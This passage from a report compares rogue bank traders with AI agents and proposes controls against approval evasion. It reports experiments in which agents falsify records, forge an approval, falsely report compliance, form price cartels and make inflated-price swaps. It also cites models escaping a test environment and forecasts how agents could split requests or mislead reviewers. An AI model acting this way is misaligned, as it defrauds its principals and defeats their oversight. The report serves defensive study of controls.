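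MacDiarmid and colleagues also found three ways to stop cheating from turning into wider misbehaviour. They could prevent the cheating itself, train the model for safety on a more varied set of tasks, or tell it during training that cheating was acceptable in that setting. The last method seems to keep the model from learning that it is the kind of system that breaks rules.

Serious cheating is also uncommon in some leading models. Google's Gemini 4 Argon rarely tried to game its grading during training, according to Dragan and Popa, and it did not sabotage safety monitoring in tests designed to tempt it. Many of the agents in Sumer Vaid's experiments rarely cheated until they saw a teammate do it.

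Bronson Schoen, who studies deceptive behaviour in AI at Apollo Research, doubts that today's incidents come from models with secret long-term plans. In an interview for The Cognitive Revolution's *RL's a Hell of a Drug*, Schoen said that current models mostly seek reward from whatever grades them. But a model with a lasting goal of its own could behave the same way during a test. For a company reviewing payments, the two kinds of agent would behave differently once they believed nobody was grading them. An agent that only wanted a good grade would then have no reason to cheat, while one with its own goal might have its best chance to do so.

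## Which strategies AI agents are likely to rediscover

AI agents are most likely to rediscover the simplest methods that bank insiders have used: splitting a request so that each part fits under a limit, and giving a reviewer an answer that sounds plausible, whether or not it is true. In experiments, agents have already falsified records and made deals with rivals to inflate their results. A scheme like Jérôme Kerviel's, which required him to keep entering new false trades, is much less likely to emerge from training, though a capable model could copy it from the published inquiries.

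The forecast for each method depends on whether the agent's tools allow it, whether it helps before the reviewer's decision is final, and whether the agent could discover it by trial and error or learn it from text. Most of the evidence comes from experiments set in made-up companies, where researchers can give an agent a goal and record everything it does.

### Agents with a target to meet

In 2023 Jérémy Scheurer and colleagues had GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, play an investment manager in a simulated stock market. The model received an insider tip and traded on it. Although nobody had told it to lie, it left the tip out when it reported the trade to its manager.

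*From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) objects that the model was continuing a story the researchers had supplied, which does not show that it had its own aim to deceive. How often the model took the trade also depended heavily on the wording of the instructions. Whether an agent was playing a role matters little to a company that loses money to it. But if behaviour depends this heavily on wording, the rate measured in one test is a poor guide to the rate in another.

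Later tests cover many more situations. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2025) presents 40 scenarios in which a performance target conflicts with a legal, ethical or safety rule. In one, an agent had to invite at least 50 eligible patients to join a clinical trial, but only 30 of the 55 in the database qualified. The other 25 had a test result of 10.5, above the cut-off of 10.0. With no evidence, one model treated these results as probable typing errors and overwrote all 25.

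Across 12 models, the share of runs with deliberate violations ranged from zero to 62.8%, and nine models broke the rules in at least a quarter of their runs. The average rate was only slightly higher when the instructions demanded that the model hit the target (about 33%) than when they only mentioned the target (about 29%). Newer models broke the rules more often than older ones in four model families and less often in five.

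Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) tested approval controls more directly in *Unfinished-Bench*. They gave 12 openly available models 97 workplace tasks that an agent could finish only by breaking a rule, for example by paying out a research grant that still lacked a second signature. The approvers were away, so the right response was to do what the rules allowed, then stop and report.

| Where the agent found the rule | Violations without added pressure | Violations when told to keep going |
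|---|---|---|
| In an internal document | 32.2% | 43.6% |
| In the user's instructions | 4.7% | 8.5% |

The agents had nearly always seen the rules they broke. When agents under pressure to keep going broke a rule in a document, they had already opened the relevant section 98.3% of the time. In a smaller sample, agents had written the rule in their reasoning before 89% of violations. Under pressure, violation rates for rules in documents ranged from 1% to 89.7% across models.

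Lee and colleagues also had another AI model read the final reports on 178 violations that happened only under pressure. The agent falsely reported compliance in 60 of them and disclosed the violation in 67. In most of the rest, it described the action without calling it a violation. One agent falsely recorded that a finance chief had approved a regulatory return by e-mail, and submitted the return. Kerviel and John Rusnak also forged approvals and confirmations.

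More capable models often follow approval rules more reliably when the rules are clear. *Business Arena* (2026), a simulated marketplace, fines agents that trade without the required approvals. Two leading models incurred no fines, while two weaker ones averaged 17 and 23 violations. But capability does not guarantee compliance, since one of the strongest models produced the most elaborate scheme in any of these tests.

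### Simulated shops and a coffee market

The AI safety company Andon Labs runs a simulation in which agents manage vending machines. In an early test, described in *Vending-Bench* (2025), one agent wrongly believed that its orders had arrived, failed to stock the machine, and announced that the business had closed. Within about a year, models could run a simulated business for a year and negotiate with competitors.

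*Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (Li, Acquisti and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,583 e-mails between agents in a simulation with several competing businesses. Each agent started with $500 and had a simulated year to make a profit. Its instructions neither allowed nor forbade deception. An AI classifier, backed by checks against the simulator's records, flagged 12.6% of the e-mails as containing a false factual claim, manipulation, collusion or a threat. About 65% of these were false claims and 21% were collusion.

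Many of the false claims may have been careless. The agents misstated past payments 137 times, although they could have checked every one of those claims against their own bank records. Of the 218 offending e-mails that came with a summary of the agent's reasoning, only 33 had a summary that confirmed a bad intention, and most of those were about collusion.

Eugene Soltes of Harvard Business School, who worked with Harper Jung and Andon Labs on tests of 20 models, is more certain about intent. He told the Harvard Gazette's *Single-minded pursuit of profit can get firms in trouble* (2026) that the misconduct was deliberate. Some agents invented company policies to avoid paying refunds, and three formed a price-fixing cartel. His view fits the collusion better than the false claims about payments, which a reviewer has to check whether or not they were deliberate.

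Results also change quickly from one model to the next. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (May 2026) reported no deception by a new Anthropic model, which still joined price cartels, though less than its predecessors did. Twelve days later, Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) called Anthropic's next model a step back.

The experiment closest to a trading fraud is *CoffeeBench* (Sugiura, Hattori and colleagues, 2026), from the AI company Sakana AI and the accounting firm KPMG. Six agents ran two farms, two coffee roasters and two shops. When the agents tried only to earn as much as possible, the roaster under test never messaged its rival. The researchers then gave both roasters a revenue target of $20,000 in 30 days, more than any model had reached without a target, and threatened to replace an agent that missed it.

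OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, running one of two rival coffee roasters, proposed that the firms sell each other 30 kg of coffee at $1,000 a kilogram, about 60 times the market price. Each firm would record $30,000 of revenue, and neither would be any richer. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5 refused every such proposal. When a second copy of GPT-6 Astra ran the rival firm, the two made such a trade in all three runs. Of two other models, one accepted in all three runs and the other in two of three.

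The researchers next switched to a profit target. The two copies of GPT-6 Astra again traded with each other at absurdly high prices, because each could count its sale as profit while keeping the goods it had bought on its books at the price it paid. Revaluing the stock at the end of the period made most of these trades pointless. The agents then began influencing the market price used in the revaluation. Travis Klein at Macquarie also changed his method after a check caught the first version.

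Confirmation would not have exposed these trades, because both sides would have agreed that the trades existed. A reviewer who compared their prices with market prices would have noticed them immediately.

There were only three runs for each pair of models, and the instructions came close to encouraging misconduct by telling the agents they could choose how to reach the revenue target. Adding a single sentence that warned of an audit or prohibited fraud stopped the trades at inflated prices.

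### The forecast for each strategy

In the table below, "likely" means a more than 50% chance that at least one of ten leading models would use the method unprompted, if a test gave them suitable tools and a reason to use it. "Possible" means a 10% to 50% chance, and "unlikely" means a chance below 10%. These ratings are judgements based on the evidence above and on how training works, and nobody has measured the chances directly.

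| Strategy | Found through training | Worked out from reading | Seen in tests | What would count against the forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Splitting a request | Likely | Likely | Not directly | The sizes of agents' requests stay the same when the company moves the limit |
| Changing records around a check | Possible | Possible | Trades timed around the end of a period, but no false entries removed before a check | Agents that know when checks happen edit records no more often just before them |
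| Controlling the reviewer's figures | Likely | Likely | Yes | Under pressure, nearly all models leave the evidence alone |
| Giving explanations that nobody checks | Likely | Likely | Yes | Agents explain themselves just as accurately when nobody checks |
| Requester and reviewer helping each other | Likely if they share a score, otherwise unlikely | Possible | Deals between rival firms only | Pairs that share a score reject as many bad requests as pairs that do not |

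**Splitting requests** needs no special tools and is easy to discover by trial and error. There seems to be no published test of whether agents do it without being told to. *FinVault* (2026), a set of tests for financial agents, covers splitting, fictitious trades and hidden ties between borrowers, but it tests whether an attacker can get the agent to do these things.

*Progressive Skill Discovery as Access Control for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) reports the nearest result, from a test of customer-support agents that could refund up to $500 and had to refer larger claims to someone else. In 9 of 60 trials with one system, the agent instead paid a partial refund within its limit, without the customer's agreement. This would count as splitting only if a second refund followed, so it supports the forecast only weakly. *AI Agents Put Corporate Card Spending Rules to the Test* (2026), from the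 payments news site PYMNTS, makes the general point that an agent can stay within a card's limit and still exceed its authority.

There is also some evidence against this. In the *Agent Money Benchmark* (2026), three leading models each passed 79 of 80 payment tasks and made no budget errors. But the tasks did not test what an agent does after a refusal, when splitting a payment becomes useful. A company could test this easily by refusing a request for 95,000, telling the agent that anything above 10,000 needs approval, and counting how often it sends smaller requests instead.

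**Timing** works only for an agent that can change its requests after submitting them. Training might teach such an agent to make a single useful edit, but it is much less likely to teach it to keep replacing one false entry with another, because that routine fails as soon as a replacement is missing. A model could learn the routine from the inquiries, which describe it in detail. The coffee agents did plan around the end of the accounting period. One proposed a swap shortly before the period ended, with payment due only afterward.

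**Control of the figures** is the strategy with the strongest evidence. Agents have altered patient records, recorded an approval that nobody gave and tried to influence the price used to value their own stock. An agent with permission to change the evidence may need only a single command to do it. This forecast could fail as models improve. One model in the tests by Li, Fung and colleagues committed no violations in 80 runs, and if most models did the same under stronger pressure, "likely" would be too strong.

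**Explanations** require only that an agent can write text. Wen and colleagues found that training on approval made models better at defending wrong answers, and the false reports in *Unfinished-Bench* came from agents that nobody had trained to deceive. AI reviewers may also make decisions without reading the requests. Soltes and Jung charged their agents for the text they processed, and some agents that had weighed each refund request began dismissing most of them, often without any review. A reviewing agent that has to save money might approve payments just as carelessly.

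**Shared interests** are harder to judge, because the experiments mostly put agents in charge of rival companies. A requester and a reviewer inside one company share more interests, especially if the company scores both on finished work. Agents can also collude without having learned a plan from text. Fortune describes a study from the Wharton School and the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology in which AI trading bots in simulated markets came to fix prices.

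*I must delete the evidence* (2026) tests an AI agent that monitors employees' messages at a fictional cryptocurrency company. The chief executive harms an employee and asks the agent to delete the evidence. The agent's instructions also tell it to obey the chief executive, so the test concerns obedience more than collusion. It resembles the case of Heartland Tri-State Bank, where the people approving Shan Hanes's transfers worked for him.

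A company can also give one agent both jobs from the start. PYMNTS's *How CFOs Are Building Approval Controls Finance Agents Can’t Break* (2026) warns that an AI with access to e-mail, purchasing, accounts and payments can undo decades of financial controls. Like Nick Leeson, such an agent would already hold both jobs, so it wouldn't need to discover a way around the separation between them.

### Are traders a good guide to AI agents?

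The trader cases are a better guide to which controls fail than to why or how often an agent would attack them. Q McCallum, in an essay republished by O'Reilly, argues that AI agents and rogue traders threaten their employers in similar ways, because both have broad powers and too little oversight, and the damage can build up for a long time before anyone notices. McCallum thinks agents could cause more trouble than traders did, because companies in every industry will use them. Galletti (2026), in *AI agents don't have to fail in order to cause major problems*, writes that in banks, too, the effects of an unexpected action can compound while the agent keeps working.

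The number of agents makes this argument stronger. Suppose any one request has a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing, by chance, a trick that gets past the reviewer. A trader who makes 20 requests a day would make such a request about once in 500 working days, or two years. Fifty copies of an agent making 200 requests each per day would make one about once a day. If the company then trains the agent on its successful requests, every copy may learn the trick.

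Agents may also have learned about the published cases, but that knowledge can help a reviewer too. Claude Sonnet 5.5 turned down the coffee swap because it recognised the revenue would have no economic substance.

The threat of prison does not deter an AI agent, though it also failed to stop Leeson and Kerviel. The coffee experiment suggests that a written warning can work surprisingly well on an agent. Where a rule is written may also matter a great deal, since the agents tested by Lee and colleagues broke rules in documents about five times as often as rules in the user's instructions. Agents will probably break a company's approval rules more often if the rules appear only in a policy manual than if they are also in the user's instructions.

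The best objection to the comparison is that the traders had motives an agent lacks. Leeson, Rusnak and Klein had losses to hide, and confessing became harder as the losses grew. Kerviel and Rusnak also stood to receive bonuses. Bronson Schoen's doubt that current models follow secret long-term plans supports this objection, as does the argument that Scheurer's model was only role-playing.

The vending-machine e-mails give the objection some support. Li, Acquisti and colleagues expected agents with falling revenue to misbehave more, as people under financial pressure do, but found no clear effect, though their estimate was too imprecise to rule out a large one. Misconduct also became less common over the simulated year, whereas Rusnak's hidden losses kept growing. The odds that an e-mail was misaligned fell by about 10% every 30 days, which would leave them at roughly a quarter of their starting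 level by the end of the year.

Low stock raised the odds by 58%, and a recent misaligned e-mail from the other side raised them by 65%. Explicit targets had a clear effect in the coffee market, and in the workplace tests so did instructions to keep going. The goal in an agent's instructions may have much of the effect that a bonus had on the traders. That would help companies, because they can rewrite the instructions.

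Another difference is that many agents start each task with no memory of the last one, while Kerviel kept his false trades consistent with one another for years. An agent that misremembers whether it has paid a supplier would struggle to maintain a fraud like his. This protection is weakening because agents can now keep notes and write programs to handle routine trades. McCallum suggests periodically clearing an agent's memory or replacing the agent. Banks get part of the same benefit by making traders take leave.

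Companies can also log everything an agent does, but logs alone may not help much. Macquarie had a record of Klein's thousands of changes, and nobody reviewed it properly. Replaying an agent's work is more valuable. A company can give the same agent the same task 100 times, changing only the approval limit, and see whether its requests change, which no bank could do with a trader. But models sometimes recognise that they are being tested, so an agent that behaves well in a replay may behave differently at work.

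The banking record also contains only frauds that somebody discovered, often after losses had become too large to hide. If Kerviel had stopped at the end of 2007, while he was still in profit, Société Générale might never have learned how he made the money. Training on approval would favour the methods that nobody noticed, which are missing from the record. A company therefore can't use the record to estimate how often to expect each strategy, or assume that the list is complete. For example, auditors have long known about companies that swap goods at inflated prices, but none of the four main bank frauds used that method.

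## Control designs that resist several strategies at once

Jérôme Kerviel at Société Générale and John Rusnak at Allfirst got past most of the checks on their trading for years. A routine calculation of how much capital the bank needed eventually exposed Kerviel, and a routine question about missing confirmations exposed Rusnak. Both checks had advantages that the earlier ones lacked, and a company can build those advantages into its controls without knowing which trick a person or an AI agent will try.

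### How the two frauds came to light

When Kerviel cancelled his eight false trades on the evening of 9 January 2008, they disappeared from the risk department's daily report, which used the latest records. But the accountants who calculated the bank's capital were working from a copy they had received at 11:47 on 8 January, so their calculation still included the trades, which added about €3 billion to his division's figure.

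The accountants' copy contained the same false entries as everyone else's data, but Kerviel could no longer change it. For the risk department, the problem ended when the figure returned to normal, whereas the accountants had to justify a figure under the capital rules. When Kerviel named a different bank as the counterparty, which cut the figure to about €390 million, they still asked for a signed contract or a similar legal document. A telephone call to that bank exposed him two days later.

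The timing was lucky. If Kerviel had cancelled the trades 32 hours earlier, the accountants' copy might not have included them.

In early December 2001, a back-office supervisor at Allfirst noticed two of Rusnak's trade tickets on an employee's desk with no confirmations attached. According to Wachtell Lipton and Promontory Financial Group, the bank's investigators, he remembered telling the employee to confirm every trade from then on. He heard of no problems and assumed the employee had done so. Eight weeks later he asked again, and again there were no confirmations. This time he had the employee go through all the option tickets. The search turned up 12 unconfirmed trades, and he had the employee call the counterparties that night.

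Rusnak responded with 12 forgeries from a computer file labelled "fake docs". The back office still insisted on confirming the trades by telephone, and on 4 February 2002 he did not come to work.

Allfirst's treasurer had already ordered Rusnak's positions closed, which would probably have exposed Rusnak anyway. The treasurer was surprised to learn that currency trading had reached $25 billion in December, and he believed that closing the positions would reveal any problem. Rusnak's supervisor estimated that closing them immediately would cost $500,000, when the hidden loss was nearly $700 million. Closing a trader's positions is a severe test of the records because the bank cannot sell assets that do not exist.

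Warnings from outside the bank had achieved less. In May 2001 someone in the market told Allied Irish Banks, Allfirst's parent, that Allfirst was trading currencies very heavily. The parent's chief executive asked Allfirst's treasurer, who replied that trading averaged $159 million a day. Trading over the following period was at least three times that. The parent accepted the answer, although it came from the manager responsible for the trading.

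A company can apply the Société Générale check to an AI agent with little effort. Its software can save each day's requests where the agent cannot edit them, and someone outside the department that runs the agent can use that copy for another job, such as preparing the tax return. If the agent later changes or withdraws a request, the saved copy will no longer match the current record.

### Three checks, or one check three times

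Suppose a company has three checks that each catch 60% of bad requests. If their mistakes are unrelated, the chance that a bad request gets past all three is 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4, or 6.4%. If all three read the same false data and miss the same requests, 40% get through.

Many companies will fall between these extremes. Suppose 20% of bad requests falsify the record that all three checks read, so that none of the checks can catch them. Each check must then miss a quarter of the other bad requests to have an overall miss rate of 40%. The share that gets past all three is:

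0.2 + 0.8 × 0.25³ = 21.25%

The company now adds a fourth check that also catches 60% of bad requests.

| Source for the fourth check | Bad requests that get past all four |
|---|---|
| The same record as the other three | 20.3% |
| A separate source | 8.5% |

At least 20% of bad requests will get through, no matter how many checks the company adds that rely on the same record. At Société Générale, the checks often relied on the same source, Kerviel himself, because staff asked him to explain their alerts.

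An AI agent can also get past good checks by trying repeatedly. If one bad request has a 6.4% chance of passing, an agent that submits 50 different versions has a 96% chance of getting at least one through (1 − 0.936⁵⁰), assuming the checks judge each version independently. If the company suspends the agent the first time a check catches a bad request, that chance falls to 6.4%.

Most rejections have innocent causes, such as a missing invoice number, and the company will want the agent to fix the error and resubmit. The company therefore has to decide in advance which reasons for rejection should trigger a suspension. An unexplained change of bank account would be a sensible choice.

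### What five samples would have found

Allfirst's internal auditors did not sample any of Rusnak's trades in 1999. In August 2000 they checked 25 transactions to see whether the back office had confirmed them properly. Most were exchange-traded products, which are hard to fake because the exchange keeps its own record. About half of the 63 currency options on the bank's books at the time were false, but the sample included only one currency option, which was genuine.

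Half the options were false, so the auditors had a 50% chance of finding a false one by checking one option. Checking two would have raised the chance to 75%, and checking five to about 97% (1 − 0.5⁵). They could have checked five without enlarging the total sample by replacing four of the exchange-traded products with options.

In general, if a share *p* of records is false, the sample size *n* that gives a chance *c* of including at least one false record is:

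*n* = log(1 − *c*) ÷ log(1 − *p*), rounded up

| Share of records that are false | Sample needed for a 95% chance of including one |
|---|---|
| 50% | 5 |
| 10% | 29 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

Sampling is therefore likely to catch schemes like Rusnak's, which need many false entries at once, but unlikely to catch a single false invoice among thousands. The auditor can improve the odds by sampling from the entries that would be most useful to falsify. Suppose an agent submits 10,000 payments, ten of them false. An auditor sampling at random would have to check about 3,000 to be very likely to find at least one false payment. If all ten are among 500 payments to new bank accounts, checking about 150 of those 500 gives the same chance.

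These figures also hold only if the auditor recognises a false record. An auditor at Allfirst might have accepted the argument that paired options needed no confirmation.

### Leave, rotation and surprise audits

American banks must have a guideline that keeps traders from trading for two weeks each year. Someone else then manages the trader's positions and may notice something odd, and a scheme that needs daily attention may fail. Rusnak took holidays, but Allfirst let him keep trading from his computer while he was away. Kerviel avoided leave. A manager two levels above him raised the matter four times and accepted his explanations, which referred repeatedly to his father's death.

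Some false entries last longer than a two-week leave. Rusnak's false options usually lasted about a month, so he could have renewed them all just before leaving and they would still have been in place when he came back. The bank would have had to rely on his replacement to notice them. Leave works better if it is longer than the maximum time the bank lets a trade go unconfirmed.

Companies can put an AI agent on leave more easily than they can a trader. They can suspend it for a month and pass its open requests to a person or to another developer's model. They also have to stop any programs the agent has scheduled and withhold its notes from its replacement. Otherwise they would repeat Allfirst's mistake of letting its trader work from home during his leave.

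Changes of supervisor are riskier. Kerviel's direct manager left in January 2007, and no replacement took over until April. In March Kerviel himself approved the results of his main portfolio. His bet against the German market grew from about €850 million in late January to about €5.5 billion by the end of March. A bank that rotates supervisors should have the outgoing and incoming ones overlap.

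Many of the figures cited to support such measures come from the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE), a professional body. Its *Occupational Fraud 2026* covers 2,402 frauds by employees, managers and owners that examiners investigated between January 2024 and September 2025. *New Report Sheds Light on Recent Fraud Trends*, a summary by the accounting firm Porte Brown, lists the controls associated with the largest differences in losses.

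| Control | Median loss, compared with victims that lacked the control |
|---|---|
| Management review | 55% lower |
| Proactive data monitoring and analysis | 53% lower |
| Formal code of conduct | 50% lower |
| Surprise audits | 50% lower |
| Job rotation and mandatory vacations | 49% lower |

These correlations do not show that the controls caused the differences in losses. A written code of conduct, for example, cannot block a payment or reveal a false trade, yet it is associated with the same difference in losses as surprise audits. Organisations that have a code probably take more care in other ways too. The data also omit frauds that a control prevented or that nobody discovered. If compulsory leave deterred only small frauds, the median loss among the remaining cases would rise, even though the leave had helped.

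Even so, the ACFE figures provide some clues. Frauds by people who refused to take vacations had a median loss of $250,000, compared with $104,000 for all cases. Tips exposed 43% of the frauds, nearly three times as many as the next most common method, and almost a third of the tips came from customers and suppliers. A company that uses a payments agent should therefore give suppliers a way to complain to someone outside the department that runs it.

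A field experiment that the economist Benjamin Olken published in 2007 provides stronger evidence for audits. It covered more than 600 Indonesian villages that were building roads with public money. Some villages, chosen at random, learned before construction that government auditors would examine their project. The others faced the usual audit chance of about 4%. Engineers later dug samples from the finished roads to estimate what the roads should have cost, and Olken compared this with what the villages reported spending.

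A guaranteed audit reduced the share of spending that went missing by about eight percentage points. Because the audited villages were chosen at random, the audits very likely caused the difference. But close to a fifth of the money still went missing in villages that knew the auditors were coming, and officials there gave more of the jobs to their relatives. Some of them may have switched to a kind of favouritism that auditors were less likely to punish. An AI agent trained under frequent audits could similarly shift towards whatever the auditors do not examine.

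### Barring one identity from two roles

In 1987 David Clark, a computer scientist at MIT, and David Wilson, of the accounting firm Ernst & Whinney, described how to build separation of duties into a computer system. They argued that military computer security focused mostly on keeping secrets, while businesses cared more about preventing improper changes to their records.

In the Clark-Wilson model, nobody edits an important record directly. Users can change it only by running an approved program that leaves the accounts consistent, for example by recording both sides of a transfer. The system holds a list of which user may run which program on which records, and whoever approves the list has to make sure that it separates duties properly. For a payments agent, the list might look like this:

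| User | Program | Records |
|---|---|---|
| Payments agent | Enter payment | Unpaid invoices |
| Manager | Release payment | Entered payments |
| Purchasing clerk | Change bank details | Supplier file |

Every program writes what it did to a log that users can add to but not rewrite. Information from outside, such as an invoice, has to pass a validity check before the system accepts it. The people who certify a program and decide who may run it cannot run it themselves. Under these rules, persuading the manager that the agent should release its own payment would achieve nothing, because the manager cannot change the list of who may run each program.

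A fixed list is awkward for a small office, where a manager may need to enter one payment and release another. The office can use a rule that applies to each transaction *t* instead:

requester(*t*) ≠ reviewer(*t*)

The manager can then do both jobs, but never for the same payment.

The model would have blocked several of the traders' methods. Kerviel could not have posted valuation adjustments or left a counterparty blank. Kweku Adoboli's trades with an unnamed "internal" counterparty at UBS would have failed too, because they recorded only one side. The model controls who changes a record and how, but it cannot establish that the record is true. Rusnak was allowed to enter options, and he entered false ones in the correct form. The assistant who entered trades for Kerviel also had permission to do so.

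The rule also depends on how the company defines a separate identity. Allfirst's investigators found instances of password sharing, which allows one person to act as two. A company could create a similar problem by letting one copy of an AI model request payments and another approve them. The system would record two users, but the copies would probably miss the same things. The company should therefore compare the model, instructions and manager behind each login as well as the login itself.

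Clark and Wilson also suggested choosing people for a task at random, so that colluders could not rely on working together. If a dishonest requester has one accomplice among ten possible reviewers, a request has a 10% chance of reaching the accomplice. If the requester splits it into ten pieces and each still needs approval, the chance that all ten reach the accomplice is one in ten billion. Random assignment achieves little if the ten reviewers are copies of one model.

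### Why UBS's own reviews did not prevent its loss

UBS studied Kerviel's fraud and then lost $2.3 billion to a similar one in 2011. Its review in July 2008 found some weaknesses but no evidence that a trader could exploit them systematically over a long period. According to the FSA, a later investigation found concealed, unauthorised trading from December 2008, five months after the review. The amounts were much smaller then than in 2011.

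The 2008 review suggested a closer look at the exchange-traded funds business, where Adoboli worked, because of its complexity. A follow-up review in December 2010 concluded that a closer look was unnecessary because a recent internal audit had included the desk in its scope.

In June 2010, UBS's internal auditors found that supervisors did not always receive the reports they needed. They rated the problem a medium risk, so UBS could close it by showing evidence of a fix, without anyone testing whether the fix worked. The auditors were satisfied that UBS had dealt with all the issues from that audit. The following year, the report on Adoboli's fund trades went to the wrong supervisor.

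In July 2011 another audit found a more serious problem with the data meant to trigger alerts for supervisors. The deadline for fixing it was 31 December, but UBS discovered its loss on 14 September.

Some of these decisions were reasonable, because a bank cannot review every desk in depth every year, and a recent audit is a fair reason to give a desk lower priority. But the follow-up review relied on an audit, and auditors could close some problems based on documents. This resembles the three checks that relied on the same record. UBS could have found out within days where the report went by entering one late trade as a test after the desk moved to a new division in April 2011.

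The move itself was a reason to retest the controls, because the desk's support staff had not finished moving when UBS discovered the loss. *Why Major Banks Are Reining in Agentic AI* (Daly, 2026) quotes similar advice from Chris Dimitriadis of ISACA, a professional association for people who audit computer systems. Dimitriadis recommends reassessing controls when a company updates an agent's model, connects the agent to a new tool, changes its instructions or broadens its mandate. He also wants auditors to test the agent's whole sequence of actions, because each step can pass its own check even when the sequence goes wrong.

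### What banks and regulators did about AI agents in 2026

During 2026, experimental OpenAI models escaped from their test environment and gained access to systems at several organisations, including the AI company Hugging Face. Several American banks then set up teams to examine the agents they had built themselves. Reuters' *Some U.S. banks tighten AI-agent controls on concern about models escaping safeguards* (2026) reports that banks were separating agents from critical systems, giving them fewer credentials and keeping passwords and records out of their reach. Banks were also limiting how long an agent could keep working, and preparing to continue operating if they had to shut one down. Reuters relied on unnamed sources, and only one mentioned the time limits, so it is unclear how many banks use them.

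Banks also worried about other companies' agents. In October, Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reported that unvetted agents were getting into customers' bank accounts. According to Daly, JPMorgan Chase, Bank of America, Citigroup, Wells Fargo and Morgan Stanley restricted or blocked such agents because it was hard to tell what a customer had authorised. Andrew Shikiar, who runs the FIDO Alliance, which sets standards for secure login, told Daly that they were right to do so until agents carry digital credentials. A bank could use these credentials to verify who authorised an agent and what it may do.

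| Measure | What it makes harder | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer credentials | Editing a request after submitting it, or changing the reviewer's figures | Splitting a request into permitted amounts |
| Limits on running time | Schemes that need constant upkeep | Anything quick, and schemes that the agent resumes from its notes |
| Separation from critical systems | Tampering with prices, ledgers or logs | False statements in the request itself |
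| Verified digital identity | Acting for a customer without permission | Misuse of genuine permission, and two logins for one model |

Most of these measures are meant to keep an agent out of systems it should not use. They would help a lot against an agent that tries to change records or control the reviewer's figures, but an approval-seeking agent may not need to do either. It can use its ordinary credentials to make ten payments of 9,500 in a few seconds, and it can mislead a reviewer with text alone. So a bank still needs limits on total payments and reviewers who get their evidence from sources other than the agent.

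Regulators moved more slowly than the banks. As of September, federal banking agencies had spent the year leaving AI agents outside their guidance (Pape, 2026, *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system*). State attorneys general were asking Congress to take the opposite approach. That month, an umbrella group for the state agencies that supervise about 79% of American banks published questions, document lists and risk tiers for examining AI (Pape, 2026, *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*). In October, Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes cited six people who said that banking regulators were increasing their scrutiny of AI (2026, *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say*).

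The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), the federal regulator that had warned Allfirst about its exchange rates in 1995, followed on 4 November with *Super Intelligence* (2026), which announced a framework for bank examiners. The title uses the federal government's new name for AI. In the framework, the OCC (2026) suggests that banks use stricter controls for agents whose failure or misuse could do more harm. By this standard, a simple program that can start payments may need tighter controls than an advanced model that only drafts internal documents.

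This is a sensible way to divide limited attention, as long as a bank considers everything an agent could do in a week and not just its largest single payment. Otherwise an agent that splits its requests will look harmless. Under the framework, banks should also show that their controls keep working, through testing, internal audit and independent challenge, which addresses the weakness in UBS's reviews. But much of the framework describes what banks "could" or "may" do and leaves a great deal to the examiner's judgement.

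### False alarms, costs and delays

Each extra check also stops some honest requests. Suppose three independent checks each flag 60% of bad requests and 5% of honest ones. The company can hold a request when any check flags it, or only when at least two do.

| Rule for holding a request | Bad requests caught | Honest requests held |
|---|---|---|
| Any one of the three checks flags it | 93.6% | 14.3% |
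| At least two flag it | 64.8% | 0.7% |

Out of 10,000 honest requests, the first rule would hold about 1,430 and the second about 70. At ten minutes each, that is roughly 240 hours of work compared with 12. A company could reasonably use the first rule for large payments to new accounts and the second for small payments to suppliers it has paid for years. It would still need a limit on the total it pays each established supplier.

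Allfirst would not pay $10,000 for an independent source of exchange rates, and later lost $691 million. The purchase would have been worthwhile if it had reduced the chance of such a loss by 1 in 69,000. But it would have stopped only one of Rusnak's methods, and the bank did not know beforehand which of many possible purchases would matter. This is a reason to spend first on checks that work against several methods, such as confirming every trade by telephone.

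Avoiding AI agents also has drawbacks. One of Reuters' sources said the Hugging Face incident had discouraged banks from using the latest models. The OCC expects AI to help banks detect fraud and defend against cyberattacks, so a bank that waits to adopt it may give up some protection.

Good evidence often takes time to collect. The accountants' figures at Société Générale arrived a week after the records they were based on, and the decisive telephone call came four days after that. Meanwhile, Kerviel was building his €49 billion position. A bank that relies on a slow check also needs a hard block on total positions to limit how much a trader can lose before the result arrives.

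A company can usually delay paying a bill without much harm. It can release small payments to known accounts immediately and hold the first large payment to a new account for two days while an employee calls the supplier and checks the request against saved records. An honest supplier would normally face that delay only once.
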